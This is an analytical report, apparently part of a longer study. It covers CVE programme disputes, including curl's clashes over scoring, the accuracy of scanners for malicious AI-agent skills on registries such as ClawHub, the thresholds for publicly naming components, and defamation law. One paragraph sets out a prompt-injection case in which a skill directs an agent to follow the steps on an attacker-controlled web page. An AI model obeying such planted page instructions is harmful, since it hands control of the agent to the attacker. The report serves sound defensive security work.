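Stenberg responded by making curl a numbering authority, so that nobody else could publish a curl record without involving the project. This gave curl control of its records but not of their scores. On 11 December 2024 curl published CVE-2024-11053, a flaw that could leak a password to a second website if curl followed a redirect while using an unusual password file. The team rated its severity low and, as usual, gave no CVSS score. CISA added a score of 9.1, and by that Sunday several security websites were reporting a critical flaw in curl.

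In *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, Stenberg (2024) reports that he proposed a score of 5.3 at 15:42 on 15 December and that CISA published its own revision, 3.4, at 18:13. (His later blog post puts the wait at under ninety minutes.) The official record was corrected within hours of the complaint, but not every copy was. A page by CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows the CVE record, with CISA's score of 3.4, alongside GitHub's advisory on the same flaw. GitHub last changed its advisory on 3 November 2025, nearly eleven months after the correction, and the advisory still rated the flaw critical, with the answers that produce a score of 9.1. A person might notice that GitHub had marked the entry as unreviewed, but a scanner might miss it.

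The third dispute was over a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate if a user typed a web address that began with a dot. Such addresses do not work on the ordinary internet, and an attack would need several other unlikely conditions. The curl team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE number. The researcher who had found the bug appealed to MITRE, and the appeal reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked the team for its reasons again in May and June, and on 24 June it agreed with curl.

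In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg defends the refusal by arguing that each new number creates work for security teams all over the world, since he estimates that about thirty billion copies of curl are in use. This is a serious argument against assigning numbers whenever in doubt, though Stenberg is also the one who decides whether his own project has a vulnerability. The appeal provided an outside check on that decision, but it took more than four months, and MITRE's published reasoning mostly repeats curl's.

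### Malicious packages, hosted tools and skills in prose

CVE rules forbid numbering authorities from treating "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. A fake wallet tracker that installs a password stealer therefore gets no CVE number. The exclusion makes sense because a CVE record usually leads to a repair, and repairing a password stealer would serve no purpose.

Authorities may assign a CVE number when someone has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious. The compromised versions of MemTensor's plugin would qualify. The postmark-mcp package is a harder case, since security firms disagree about whether its publisher or an intruder added the line of code that copied users' emails.

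The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a separate public database of malicious packages, whose entries have identifiers beginning with "MAL". OSV republishes these entries, including MAL-2025-47604 for postmark-mcp, alongside ordinary vulnerabilities. Scanners can read both kinds of entry in the same format, but users need different advice. Someone with an old copy of mcp-remote should upgrade it, while someone with a malicious package should delete it and replace any passwords it could have read. The OpenSSF database identifies a package by its registry and name. This works for npm, but a skill shared as a folder may have no reliable equivalent.

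Hosted tools fit the CVE format poorly. When an MCP server runs on its operator's computers, users have no version to check or update to install, and the operator can change the code at any time. CVE rules do allow records for such services, with a special tag, and the issuing authority can give dates instead of version numbers. A record is most useful when users still need to act after the operator's fix, for example by replacing a stolen login token.

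When a skill is written in prose, it can be hard to tell where the flaw is. Suppose a skill tells the agent to read a web page and carry out the steps it finds there. An attacker who controls the page can then control the agent. The fault might lie with the skill, the agent or the model, and the attack may work with one model and fail with another. A CVE rule for ordinary software could apply here. If there is a safe way to use the underlying product, each program that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, a single number covers the problem. By analogy, the skill is at fault if the agent offers a safe way to handle untrusted pages, and otherwise the agent is. Applying this rule would still take judgement, because nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every hostile instruction.

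The rules are more helpful with components that are risky by design. Authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but may decline if the setting is well documented and widely known. For example, ClawHub rated the Roku controller suspicious because its publisher had not fully disclosed the ways it could receive commands. If those were open by default, the missing documentation could itself be grounds for a CVE number.

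### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal funding for the CVE programme was about to run out. CISA extended the contract late on the night before it would have lapsed, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Hartman, a senior CISA official, later described the episode as a "contract administration issue" rather than a shortage of money. The difference hardly mattered to the companies that depend on the records, since either problem could have stopped the service.

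The CVE programme's funding now looks more secure. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO, 2026) reported a renegotiated contract and, citing unnamed sources, a protected line in CISA's budget. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

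Volume is the harder problem. The programme published a little over 40,000 records in 2024, and by mid-September 2026 it had already published more than 67,000 that year. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, driven partly by AI-assisted research. Submissions to NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In early 2025, Stenberg thought NVD was overwhelmed, and the deferred entry for mcp-remote suggests that it has not caught up. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

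The curl project shows how the increase affects maintainers. In April 2026 Stenberg said that security reports were arriving at a little over double the previous year's rate, mostly from people who used AI. He found the quality high, but the team confirmed one of that week's seven reports as a vulnerability. On 5 November an automated Anthropic scanner, which curl had invited to examine its code, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported that Anthropic rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. Publishers of agent components will probably face similar surges in reports, and most will have no security team to sort them.

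A CISA white paper published on 23 September 2026 proposes a "Quality Era" for the CVE programme, with better governance, wider participation, better data systems and more reliable records. Several experts were unconvinced. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, supported everything in the paper but objected that it did not address the programme's most important problem, the "huge and growing percentage" of new records without a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck said the programme could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but does not publish the results.

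### What agent registries could copy

The neutral wording would be the easiest feature to adopt. A registry could require every warning to name the component, state the type of finding, describe the behaviour and link to evidence, without advertising or guesses about motive. The database entry for postmark-mcp shows that this would work even for malicious components.

A permanent number for each finding would help most after a component is removed. By July, ClawHub's public interface identified few of the malicious skills that researchers had confirmed in an April copy of the registry. If each finding had received its own number, people could have looked it up after the listing was gone. The warning would also need to identify the exact component, and Alrich's complaint suggests that registries should require an exact identifier from the start. A skill's identifier should include at least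 the registry, the owner, the short name, the version and a fingerprint of the files, because copies circulate under other names.

CVE records can also cover affected versions that aren't consecutive. The curl record on CIRCL's page lists each affected release separately and marks all others as unaffected. A similar warning could cover the malicious releases of MemTensor's plugin without flagging the clean ones between them.

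The CVE practice of showing disputes publicly is worth copying, but with more care. The CVE Board has debated what to do about permanently disputed records. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others saw more value in showing users both views. Showing both views suits a disagreement about whether a skill disclosed what it can do. It is much less suitable for a component reported for stealing passwords, because an attacker can file an objection as easily as an honest publisher can. A blocking tool should therefore keep blocking a component while a reviewer examines the objection, unless the evidence for the original finding was weak.

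Registries should not copy the single severity score. Stenberg argues that one number cannot describe a flaw in software that people use in many different ways. His argument is even stronger for agents, because the same flawed skill may be harmless in a sandbox and disastrous on a computer that holds a company's passwords. A list of what the skill can reach would be more useful to users, who could compare it with what their own agent can access.

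Corrections to a warning also have to reach its copies. A registry could give each warning a revision date and ask anyone who republishes it to check for changes, but GitHub's advisory on curl is a reason to doubt this would be enough. Agents could avoid relying on copies by querying the issuing registry each time they load a component.

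## False positives and the evidence a public warning needs

Once a registry publishes warnings that programs can read, one mistaken entry can block an honest publisher's skill on every computer that checks the list. Most warnings will start with an automated scanner, because nobody can read tens of thousands of skills by hand. How far to trust a scanner's flag depends on how accurate the scanner is and how rare malicious skills are.

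### The precision of a scanner's flag

A false positive is a finding that a component is unsafe when it is not unsafe in the way stated. Three rates determine how many of a scanner's flags are false positives. Prevalence is the share of all components that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious components that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless components that it flags. Together they give the scanner's precision, which is the share of flagged components that really are malicious:

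precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When malicious components are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones, because so many harmless components could be flagged by mistake.

*MalSkillBench* tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones, which were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The most balanced scanner was AI-Infra-Guard, a language-model-based tool from the Chinese company Tencent. It caught 86.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 620 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 15.5%. Agent Scan, from the security firm Snyk, flagged only 82 benign skills but caught 28.7% of the malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged four benign skills and caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

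About half the skills in this test were malicious, so 84.6% of AI-Infra-Guard's flags were correct. Real registries contain a much smaller share of malicious skills. In May 2026, ClawHub's review system labelled about 0.3% of its skills malicious. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 300 malicious skills and 99,700 harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard would flag about 260 of the malicious skills and 15,450 of the harmless ones, so only about 1.7% of its flags would be correct.

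| Scanner | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.3% prevalence, with recall from the whole test | Precision at 0.3% prevalence, with recall on skills found in the wild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 4% | 10% |
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 39% | 73% |

The last two columns differ because a language model wrote most of the malicious skills in the test, to cover many kinds of attack. Attackers had uploaded only 703 of them to ClawHub. On those 703, recall was 74.0% for AI-Infra-Guard, 77.2% for Snyk and 87.9% for VirusTotal. VirusTotal's recall was so high because 609 of the 703 delivered malware, which antivirus engines often recognise. It caught only three of the 33 whose main purpose was to steal credentials directly. If all attackers switched to direct credential theft, VirusTotal's precision would drop from 73% to about 21%.

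Sentry's skill scanner, in its full mode, had the best overall score in the test but would be a poor basis for naming anyone. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 benign ones, which gives a precision of about 1.2% at the same prevalence. Scanners that use a language model can analyze a skill's instructions and code together, so they detect attacks that antivirus engines miss. But they also flag harmless skills that install a helper program, run shell commands or ask for a login token. Such a scanner is useful for choosing which skills a person should read first.

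### How much the assumptions matter

The calculation assumes that 0.3% of skills are malicious, but this share changes over time. Koi audited ClawHub at the start of February and found that about 12% of its skills were malicious. With that prevalence and the recall on skills found in the wild, AI-Infra-Guard's precision would have been 39% and VirusTotal's 99%. The same flag was therefore much stronger evidence during the ClawHavoc campaign than after ClawHub removed the campaign's skills.

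A second assumption is that the false-positive rates from the test apply to the rest of the registry. The 4,000 benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. A skill that VirusTotal flagged was less likely to get into the benign set, so its four false positives there probably understate its false-positive rate.

In a broader sample, Koc and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 1,847 of the 41,743 skills whose final ClawHub verdict was clean, or 4.4%. If all of these flags were mistakes, VirusTotal's precision at 0.3% prevalence would be about 6% instead of 73%. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because the flags include VirusTotal's milder "suspicious" status and some of the clean verdicts may be wrong. Still, neither figure is reliable enough to quote as VirusTotal's precision.

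Showing that a scanner is accurate enough would also take a very large test. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, a scanner with VirusTotal's recall on real attacks could wrongly flag at most one harmless skill in about 3,400 and still have 90% of its flags be correct. In a test with 4,000 harmless skills, one extra false positive could make the scanner miss that standard.

### When several scanners agree

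Koc and colleagues' data suggests that waiting for several scanners to flag the same skill would not work well as a way to reduce mistakes on ClawHub. Their snapshot of 31 May 2026 covers 67,453 skills and three families of scanner: VirusTotal, static analysis (which searches the files for risky patterns) and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 skills were flagged by all three. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, which is only slightly better than chance.

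Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector checks what the skill's instructions let an agent do. Of the 206 skills with a final ClawHub verdict of "malicious", VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14.

At most 14 of the 468 skills flagged by all three scanners, or 3%, can have received a malicious verdict. A unanimous flag seems to have mainly indicated a powerful skill that needed review. Waiting for all three to agree would also have missed many of the 206 skills that ClawHub considered malicious, since no scanner had flagged 50 of them.

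The verdicts are also uncertain, since they come from a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5. Koc and colleagues call these labels "silver-standard". People have independently verified some of the malicious skills, but the published dataset does not include the human labels. The study can therefore show that the scanners disagree, but not which of them was right.

A scanner's agreement with the model's verdict is weak evidence that the scanner is accurate, because the model's input included the scanners' results. SkillSpector also uses a language model, which may make the same mistakes. The 0.3% prevalence in the calculation above comes from these verdicts, so it is uncertain too.

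### What manual review changed

Checking flags by hand can remove many false positives. *MalSkills* scanned 150,108 skills and flagged 620. Two researchers independently examined every flagged skill, and a third resolved their disagreements. They confirmed 400 of the flags, or 65%. In an earlier test on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, 95% of the detector's flags were correct.

The paper says the drop from 95% to 65% occurred because malicious skills are rare in real registries, but their rarity alone would have caused a much larger drop. The detector wrongly flagged five of the 100 benign skills in the test. At that rate it would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills across the registries, but the reviewers rejected only 220. The detector's false-positive rate must therefore have been far lower on real registries than in the test, which used popular skills. The same could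 be true of AI-Infra-Guard, so the 1.7% figure holds only if its test results carry over to a real registry.

Precision also varied between registries, even though the detector and the reviewers were the same. The reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flags (91%) on ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 (26%) on another catalogue, Skills Directory. The formula would predict this difference, since the confirmed share of malicious skills was about eight times higher on ClawHub. A publisher whose skill was flagged on Skills Directory was therefore much more likely to be innocent than one flagged on ClawHub.

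Many of the rejected flags concerned skills that downloaded and ran an installer or used credentials to reach a remote service. Reviewers often cannot tell from such a skill's files alone whether it is malicious, because they also need to examine the program it downloads.

The number of false positives also depends on the language model. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.3-Codex with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the detector wrongly flagged 24 of the 100 benign test skills instead of five. A public warning based on a scan should therefore give the scanner's version and the model it used, so that others can repeat the scan.

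### What running the skills changed

Watching what a skill does provides better evidence than reading its files, but it does not establish intent. Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 of 98,380 skills that matched suspicious patterns. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look, such as contacting an undocumented server or sending out planted passwords. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

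If Liu and colleagues had published the results of the pattern search, they would have named about 27 skills for every one they confirmed. Even of the skills that behaved suspiciously when run, the reviewers confirmed only about one in five. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. A smaller number contained incomplete or dormant code that did nothing harmful during the test.

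The method also misses attacks. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so malicious code that waited longer would have gone undetected. The researchers later checked 413 of the unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired in time. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the 157 as a minimum.

Liu and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 skills as outside confirmation of their findings. The removals offer some support, but a registry may remove a skill as a precaution after a credible report, without confirming the report independently.

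Repeating the tests later may be difficult. *MalSkills* could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and Liu and colleagues' published scanning program detected just six of them. The other 51 were not necessarily harmless, since the files or the servers they contacted may have changed. Anyone who publishes a finding therefore has good reason to keep the original files, the network records and the reviewers' notes. If the skill's publisher disputes the finding months later, neither side may be able to reproduce the test.

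### When reviewers disagree

These studies treat the reviewers' final decision as correct, but human reviewers often disagree. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) tests a detector called Locate-and-Judge on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small language model finds the passages of a skill that draw most of its attention as instructions, and a stronger model then judges them. The researchers set the detector's threshold so that it produced no false positives in their laboratory tests.

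Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills from marketplaces. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use tools (such as software for security testing) and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121.

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, based on 131 malicious skills among the 158 they classed as either malicious or false alarms. This excludes the disputed skills and the dual-use tools. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359 flags. The share would be 70% if every disputed skill were also malicious.

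Leaving out disputed cases is reasonable when comparing detectors on clear examples, but a registry has to decide what to tell users about each of the 121 skills. If two security researchers who can inspect the whole skill cannot agree that it is malicious, the registry should not call it malicious without further evidence.

Some false alarms came from skills that tried to improve security, such as several that warned users about malware and others that contained fake passwords for testing a scanner. Some of the confirmed malicious skills had words such as "stealer" in their titles, and Etteib and colleagues suspect that people had uploaded these for testing. The researchers still counted them as malicious because another skill could tell an agent to download one. That rule is sensible for a detector, but the resulting count includes skills whose authors may not have intended to steal from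 anyone.

### Why counts of malicious ClawHub skills differ

Researchers have published very different counts of the malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi reported 341, and two days later an early Snyk audit, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), confirmed 76.

| Audit | Date | ClawHub skills examined | Counted as malicious | Who or what decided |
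| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | A researcher validated each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | People reviewed some of the flags |
| *MalSkills* | Early 2026 | 37,858 | 230 (0.6%) | People reviewed every flag |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | 30,228 | 48 (0.2%) | Two reviewers agreed |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | A language model |

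The first two counts differ mostly because of verification. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. The scanner reported at least one critical finding in 534 skills, but this is not a count of malware either. The critical checks flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh, according to the same researchers. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a 3% false-positive rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them, and it would produce more than 100 false positives on ClawHub.

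Duplicates can change a count even more. For its test set, *MalSkills* recovered 597 reported skills from an archive of ClawHub, but kept only 100 after removing identical copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted different versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under another name or account separately.

Users need a list of every copy of a malicious skill to check whether one they installed is dangerous. Estimating how many attackers are active requires grouping the copies, since two accounts uploaded 569 of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*.

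The audits also define "malicious" differently. Etteib and colleagues counted skills that would harm the user, the user's computer or the agent's intended work. They put offensive tools in a separate category, and their study mostly did not cover attacks hidden in a skill's program code. ClawHub's verdict can also cover tools that might harm people other than the user, such as the stealth browser skill pkiv/browse.

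ClawHub also removed many malicious skills and grew more than twentyfold between Koi's audit and the end of May, so the drop from 12% to 0.3% does not show that attackers gave up. To estimate its scanner's precision, a registry should use the prevalence of malicious skills among those it is scanning now, which it can estimate by having people review a random sample. At 0.3%, the sample would have to be large, since 1,000 skills would contain only about three malicious ones.

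### The publisher's side

A single badly designed rule can produce many accusations. K-Dense, a company that makes AI tools for scientists, publishes a library of 163 skills for research tasks such as analysing gene sequences. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the library and publishes the results of a third-party security scan. In August 2026 the scanner reported 988 findings and rated 34 of them critical.

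Of these 34 findings, 28 came from three rules that fire when a skill reads an environment variable (a setting that often holds a password or key) and makes a network call. A program that steals passwords does both, but so does any skill that uses a researcher's own key to log in to a scientific database. K-Dense calls this pattern a systematic false positive. Eight of the 11 skills with critical findings declare such a credential in their header.

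The company is judging its own work. Its reviewers concluded that none of the 33 critical findings in a July scan was genuine, but they had not yet reviewed the 34 from August. They also confirmed one finding from another rule and fixed the problem. The explanation for the 28 findings is convincing because anyone can check it against the code, but it does not cover the other six.

These 28 findings may all come from the same mistake, so they should not count as 28 separate pieces of evidence. The total of 988 is even less informative. Almost half of the findings concern combinations of skills, and one of them treats nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for passing on stolen information. Kassis and colleagues decline to count these findings as vulnerabilities. A headline about "34 critical security findings" in the library would be accurate, but many readers would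 take it to mean 34 dangerous flaws.

A second complaint is harder to judge. ClawHub flagged clawsy, a skill that connects OpenClaw to a Mac app for sharing screenshots and files, as suspicious. The skill's publisher, iret77, disputes the flag in *False positive*, issue 781 in ClawHub's GitHub repository. iret77 suggests that earlier versions triggered the flag because they included an installation script, which copied files into OpenClaw's folder, changed its settings and restarted part of the program. Version 0.9.34 contains only documentation, and iret77 asked ClawHub to scan it again and remove the flag.

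The new package contains no program files, as the publisher says, but its instructions still direct the user to download a script from GitHub and run it immediately. The code is now outside the package, so a scan of the package will miss it, and iret77 can change it without publishing a new version on ClawHub. The ClawHavoc attackers also kept their malware outside the skill's files. But many honest developers distribute software this way, and iret77 says the code is public. The complaint contains no evidence that clawsy is malicious.

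ClawHub could resolve much of this dispute by replacing "suspicious" with a more exact warning. It could say that the skill's instructions download and run a script from the publisher's GitHub account, and that ClawHub has not checked the script. The publisher could hardly dispute this, since the complaint quotes the command.

### When to name a component

Even after a review, the people who made a finding will rarely be certain it is true. They have to weigh the risk of accusing an innocent publisher against the risk of failing to warn people who use a malicious component. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, H the harm done by naming a safe component, and B the harm prevented by naming a malicious one.

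Naming the component has an expected benefit of p × B, because it averts harm only if the finding is true. It has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, because it harms an innocent publisher only if the finding is false. Naming does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If wrongly naming a component would do as much harm as a correct warning would prevent, naming it is worthwhile when the finding is more likely true than false. If wrongly naming it would do nine times as much harm, the finding has to be more than 90% likely to be true.

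B should include only the harm that naming would prevent and other measures would not. For example, if a registry has already blocked new downloads, a public warning mainly helps people who installed the component earlier.

In a hypothetical case, a registry has blocked a skill that 400 people have installed. If the skill is malicious, a public warning would prevent 20 thefts averaging $1,500, so B is $30,000. If it is harmless, the accusation would cost its publisher and honest users $90,000, which is H. The threshold is 90,000 ÷ 120,000, or 75%. A VirusTotal flag falls just short even at the favourable estimate of 73%, and an AI-Infra-Guard flag, at 1.4%, falls far short.

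Suppose a reviewer reads the flagged skill and concludes that it is malicious. This reviewer condemns 95% of malicious skills but wrongly condemns 2% of harmless ones. If VirusTotal raised the original flag, the finding is about 99% likely to be true, and the registry should name the skill. If AI-Infra-Guard raised it, the probability is only about 40%, because AI-Infra-Guard flags so many harmless skills that even a 2% error rate produces more wrong accusations than right ones.

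The calculation also holds only if the reviewer and the scanner make unrelated mistakes. The same alarming command might mislead both, which would make the finding less reliable than it appears. After a weak flag, the registry therefore needs more than a second opinion that the skill looks dangerous. It needs evidence of a kind that harmless skills would almost never produce, such as a decoded command that installs a known password stealer.

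Nobody can measure H and B precisely, but a rough estimate is often good enough. If H is between one and three times B, the threshold is between 50% and 75%. A finding that is 99% likely to be true meets the threshold anywhere in that range, and one that is 40% likely falls below it.

The threshold also depends on what the warning claims. A statement that clawsy's instructions run an unchecked script is almost certainly true and would do clawsy's publisher less damage than the word "malicious", so both p and H count in favour of publishing it. But a milder warning averts less harm, because fewer people will act on it, and it would be much too weak for a skill that sends passwords to a stranger.

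One objection is that a large enough B can justify an accusation on very little evidence. If a component is so popular that B is 19 times H, the threshold falls to 5%. A registry that named every component just above this threshold would be wrong about almost 19 out of 20 publishers. Warning users about the risk might still be justified, but calling all 20 components malicious would not be, because people have a claim not to be falsely accused even when the accusation would help others. A registry can respect that claim by setting a high minimum probability for the word "malicious" and using the formula for more neutral warnings.

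### Who bears the harm

The people who decide whether to name a component usually bear little of either harm. Most of H falls on the publisher, who may lose users, income and reputation, and some falls on users who give up a useful tool. B belongs to the users whose passwords and money a correct warning would protect, their employers, and anyone whose private data they hold.

A security firm, which has products to sell, may be tempted to publish on weaker evidence than the formula allows. A lawsuit such as the one Koi has faced can make the firm bear part of H, but a hobbyist may not be able to afford a lawyer, and a wealthy company can sue even over a true finding. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore make firms too cautious about naming rich publishers' components while doing little to protect poor publishers.

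A registry may be tempted to remove a suspected malicious component quietly, because a public warning would be an embarrassing admission that the registry distributed it, and the accusation could be false. But quiet removal leaves people who have already installed the component without a warning.

Academic researchers can reduce the harm from false positives by withholding names. Liu and colleagues identified the 157 skills they reported by code and did not publish the skill authors' names or repository addresses. In ambiguous cases, they made no public accusation and left the decision to the maintainers. This protected any publisher they had misjudged, but users could not tell from the codes whether they had installed one of the skills.

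The formula also sets a lower threshold for naming new publishers than established ones. A week-old account has few users and little reputation to lose, so H is small. Because the ClawHavoc attackers relied on such accounts, a reviewer may also be quicker to believe a new publisher is guilty. Honest newcomers are therefore the most likely to be named by mistake, and they have the fewest users who could speak up for them.

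## When calling software malicious can lead to a lawsuit

A software publisher who believes a public warning about its product is false can sue whoever issued it. In the United States the usual claim is defamation, but software makers have also sued for false advertising and for interference with their business. The wording of the warning can decide the case. In a lawsuit between two security companies, an appeals court treated "malicious" as a factual claim that a court can test, but "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion that can't be disproved.

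### What a publisher has to prove

Defamation law differs from state to state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated it to someone else, was at fault and caused harm.

A skill has no legal reputation of its own, so a warning about it can defame its publisher only if readers would take it as a statement about the publisher. Readers seldom take "this skill contains a flaw" that way, since careful programmers make mistakes, but they would take "this skill exists to steal passwords" that way if they know who published it.

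The second element, which lawyers call publication, covers more than public posts. A private email to ClawHub accusing someone of theft would count, although many states protect good-faith reports to people with a legitimate interest in receiving them.

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person or company usually has to show negligence, meaning the speaker did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Few publishers of skills are public figures, so a court would probably look closely at how the speaker checked the finding. Someone who published a scanner's raw flags, most of which may be wrong, would be in a much weaker position than someone who decoded the skill's commands first.

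Harm usually means lost customers or a damaged reputation. Many states presume harm when the speaker accuses someone of a serious crime or of dishonesty in business.

Publishers can also bring three related claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Trade libel | A false statement about a product, which the speaker knew was false or made recklessly, and a specific financial loss |
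| False advertising | A false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, likely to influence buyers and injure the plaintiff |
| Interference with business | The defendant knew of a business relationship and deliberately damaged it by improper means |

Trade libel covers attacks on a product rather than on the person behind it. It is hard to prove because a publisher who gives a skill away may have no lost sales to show, and an honest mistake by the accuser is normally not enough for liability.

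The false advertising claim comes from the Lanham Act, a 1946 federal statute. The plaintiff generally doesn't have to show carelessness, so a firm that checked its finding properly could still lose. But the statement has to appear in advertising or promotion, so the risk is low for an academic with nothing to sell and higher for a security firm that ends its report with an invitation to buy.

People who run password stealers rarely sue when their software is called malicious, because they would normally have to reveal who they are and give documents to the other side. Whoever runs the account behind hundreds of the ClawHavoc skills is therefore unlikely to sue. The legal risk is greatest when the named product is borderline and has a real company behind it. Analysts also find these products the hardest to classify.

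### The main defences

Truth defeats a defamation claim. In most cases about matters of public concern, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement was false. Small errors do not matter if the substance of the statement is true. A firm that misreported a malicious skill's download count would probably be safe, but one that listed a clean version as malicious would have got the substance wrong.

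A speaker can also defend an opinion by disclosing the facts behind it. If a researcher prints a skill's code and concludes that nobody should install it, readers can look at the code and disagree. The defence fails if the disclosed facts are wrong or leave out something important. Starting a sentence with "in our opinion" does not protect the speaker if the rest implies a false fact that readers cannot check.

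Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects makers of filtering software when they give others the technical means to restrict access to material the makers consider objectionable. This defence fits a tool that blocks skills much better than a blog post about them. Another part of Section 230 generally protects a website from liability for what other people write. ClawHub could rely on that part when it displays VirusTotal's verdict, but probably not when it publishes its own.

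Even a defendant with a good defence may spend years in court. Most states therefore have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which punish people for speaking on public matters. In California, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable chance of winning, or the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* describes these motions as routine in defamation cases.

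The protection has limits for security firms. California's law does not cover some statements a business makes about its own or a competitor's products to win customers. The rules are also less certain in federal court. The Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter June 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether federal judges can award these fees when they dismiss a case in the ordinary way.

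English law puts a heavier burden on the speaker, who has to establish truth or another defence. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the statement was false or that the speaker was careless. Since the Defamation Act 2013, however, a plaintiff has to show serious harm to reputation, and a company has to show serious financial loss. The Act protects honest opinion if the speaker indicates its basis, and a statement on a matter of public interest if the speaker reasonably believed that publishing it served that interest. Judges applying the public interest defence often consider whether the speaker asked the other side for comment, so a firm that names a component without contacting its publisher takes a greater risk in London than in California.

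### Enigma v. Malwarebytes, ruling by ruling

Enigma Software sells SpyHunter and RegHunter, and Malwarebytes sells a competing security program. In October 2016, Malwarebytes adopted tougher criteria for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), and its program began to quarantine SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2 and label them as PUPs and "threats". Malwarebytes says they were scareware, which it defines as software that presents harmless files as alarming problems.

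Enigma disputes this and alleges that Malwarebytes was retaliating for Enigma's lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a review site that Enigma says earned commissions from Malwarebytes. In December 2016 Enigma offered its customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes then blocked Enigma's web domains with the message "Malicious Website Blocked", but later stopped.

Malwarebytes won the first ruling on the substance in November 2017, when a federal district court in California dismissed the suit under Section 230, relying on *Zango v. Kaspersky*. Zango made adware, and Kaspersky's antivirus program blocked it. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied a tool for filtering material it considered objectionable. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company might use such broad immunity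 to block its rivals.

Enigma made that accusation against Malwarebytes, and in 2019 the appeals court reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. It held that the immunity does not cover blocking driven by hostility to a competitor. Judge Rawlinson dissented, objecting that the majority had put policy ahead of the statute's text and earlier cases. She had a point about the text, since the statute protects blocking of whatever the provider "considers" objectionable and does not mention competitors. The exception is also easy to invoke at the start of a case, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. But without it, a security company could disable a rival's product on millions of computers without having to justify doing so.

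The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, records that Justice Thomas used the occasion to criticise how courts read Section 230 generally.

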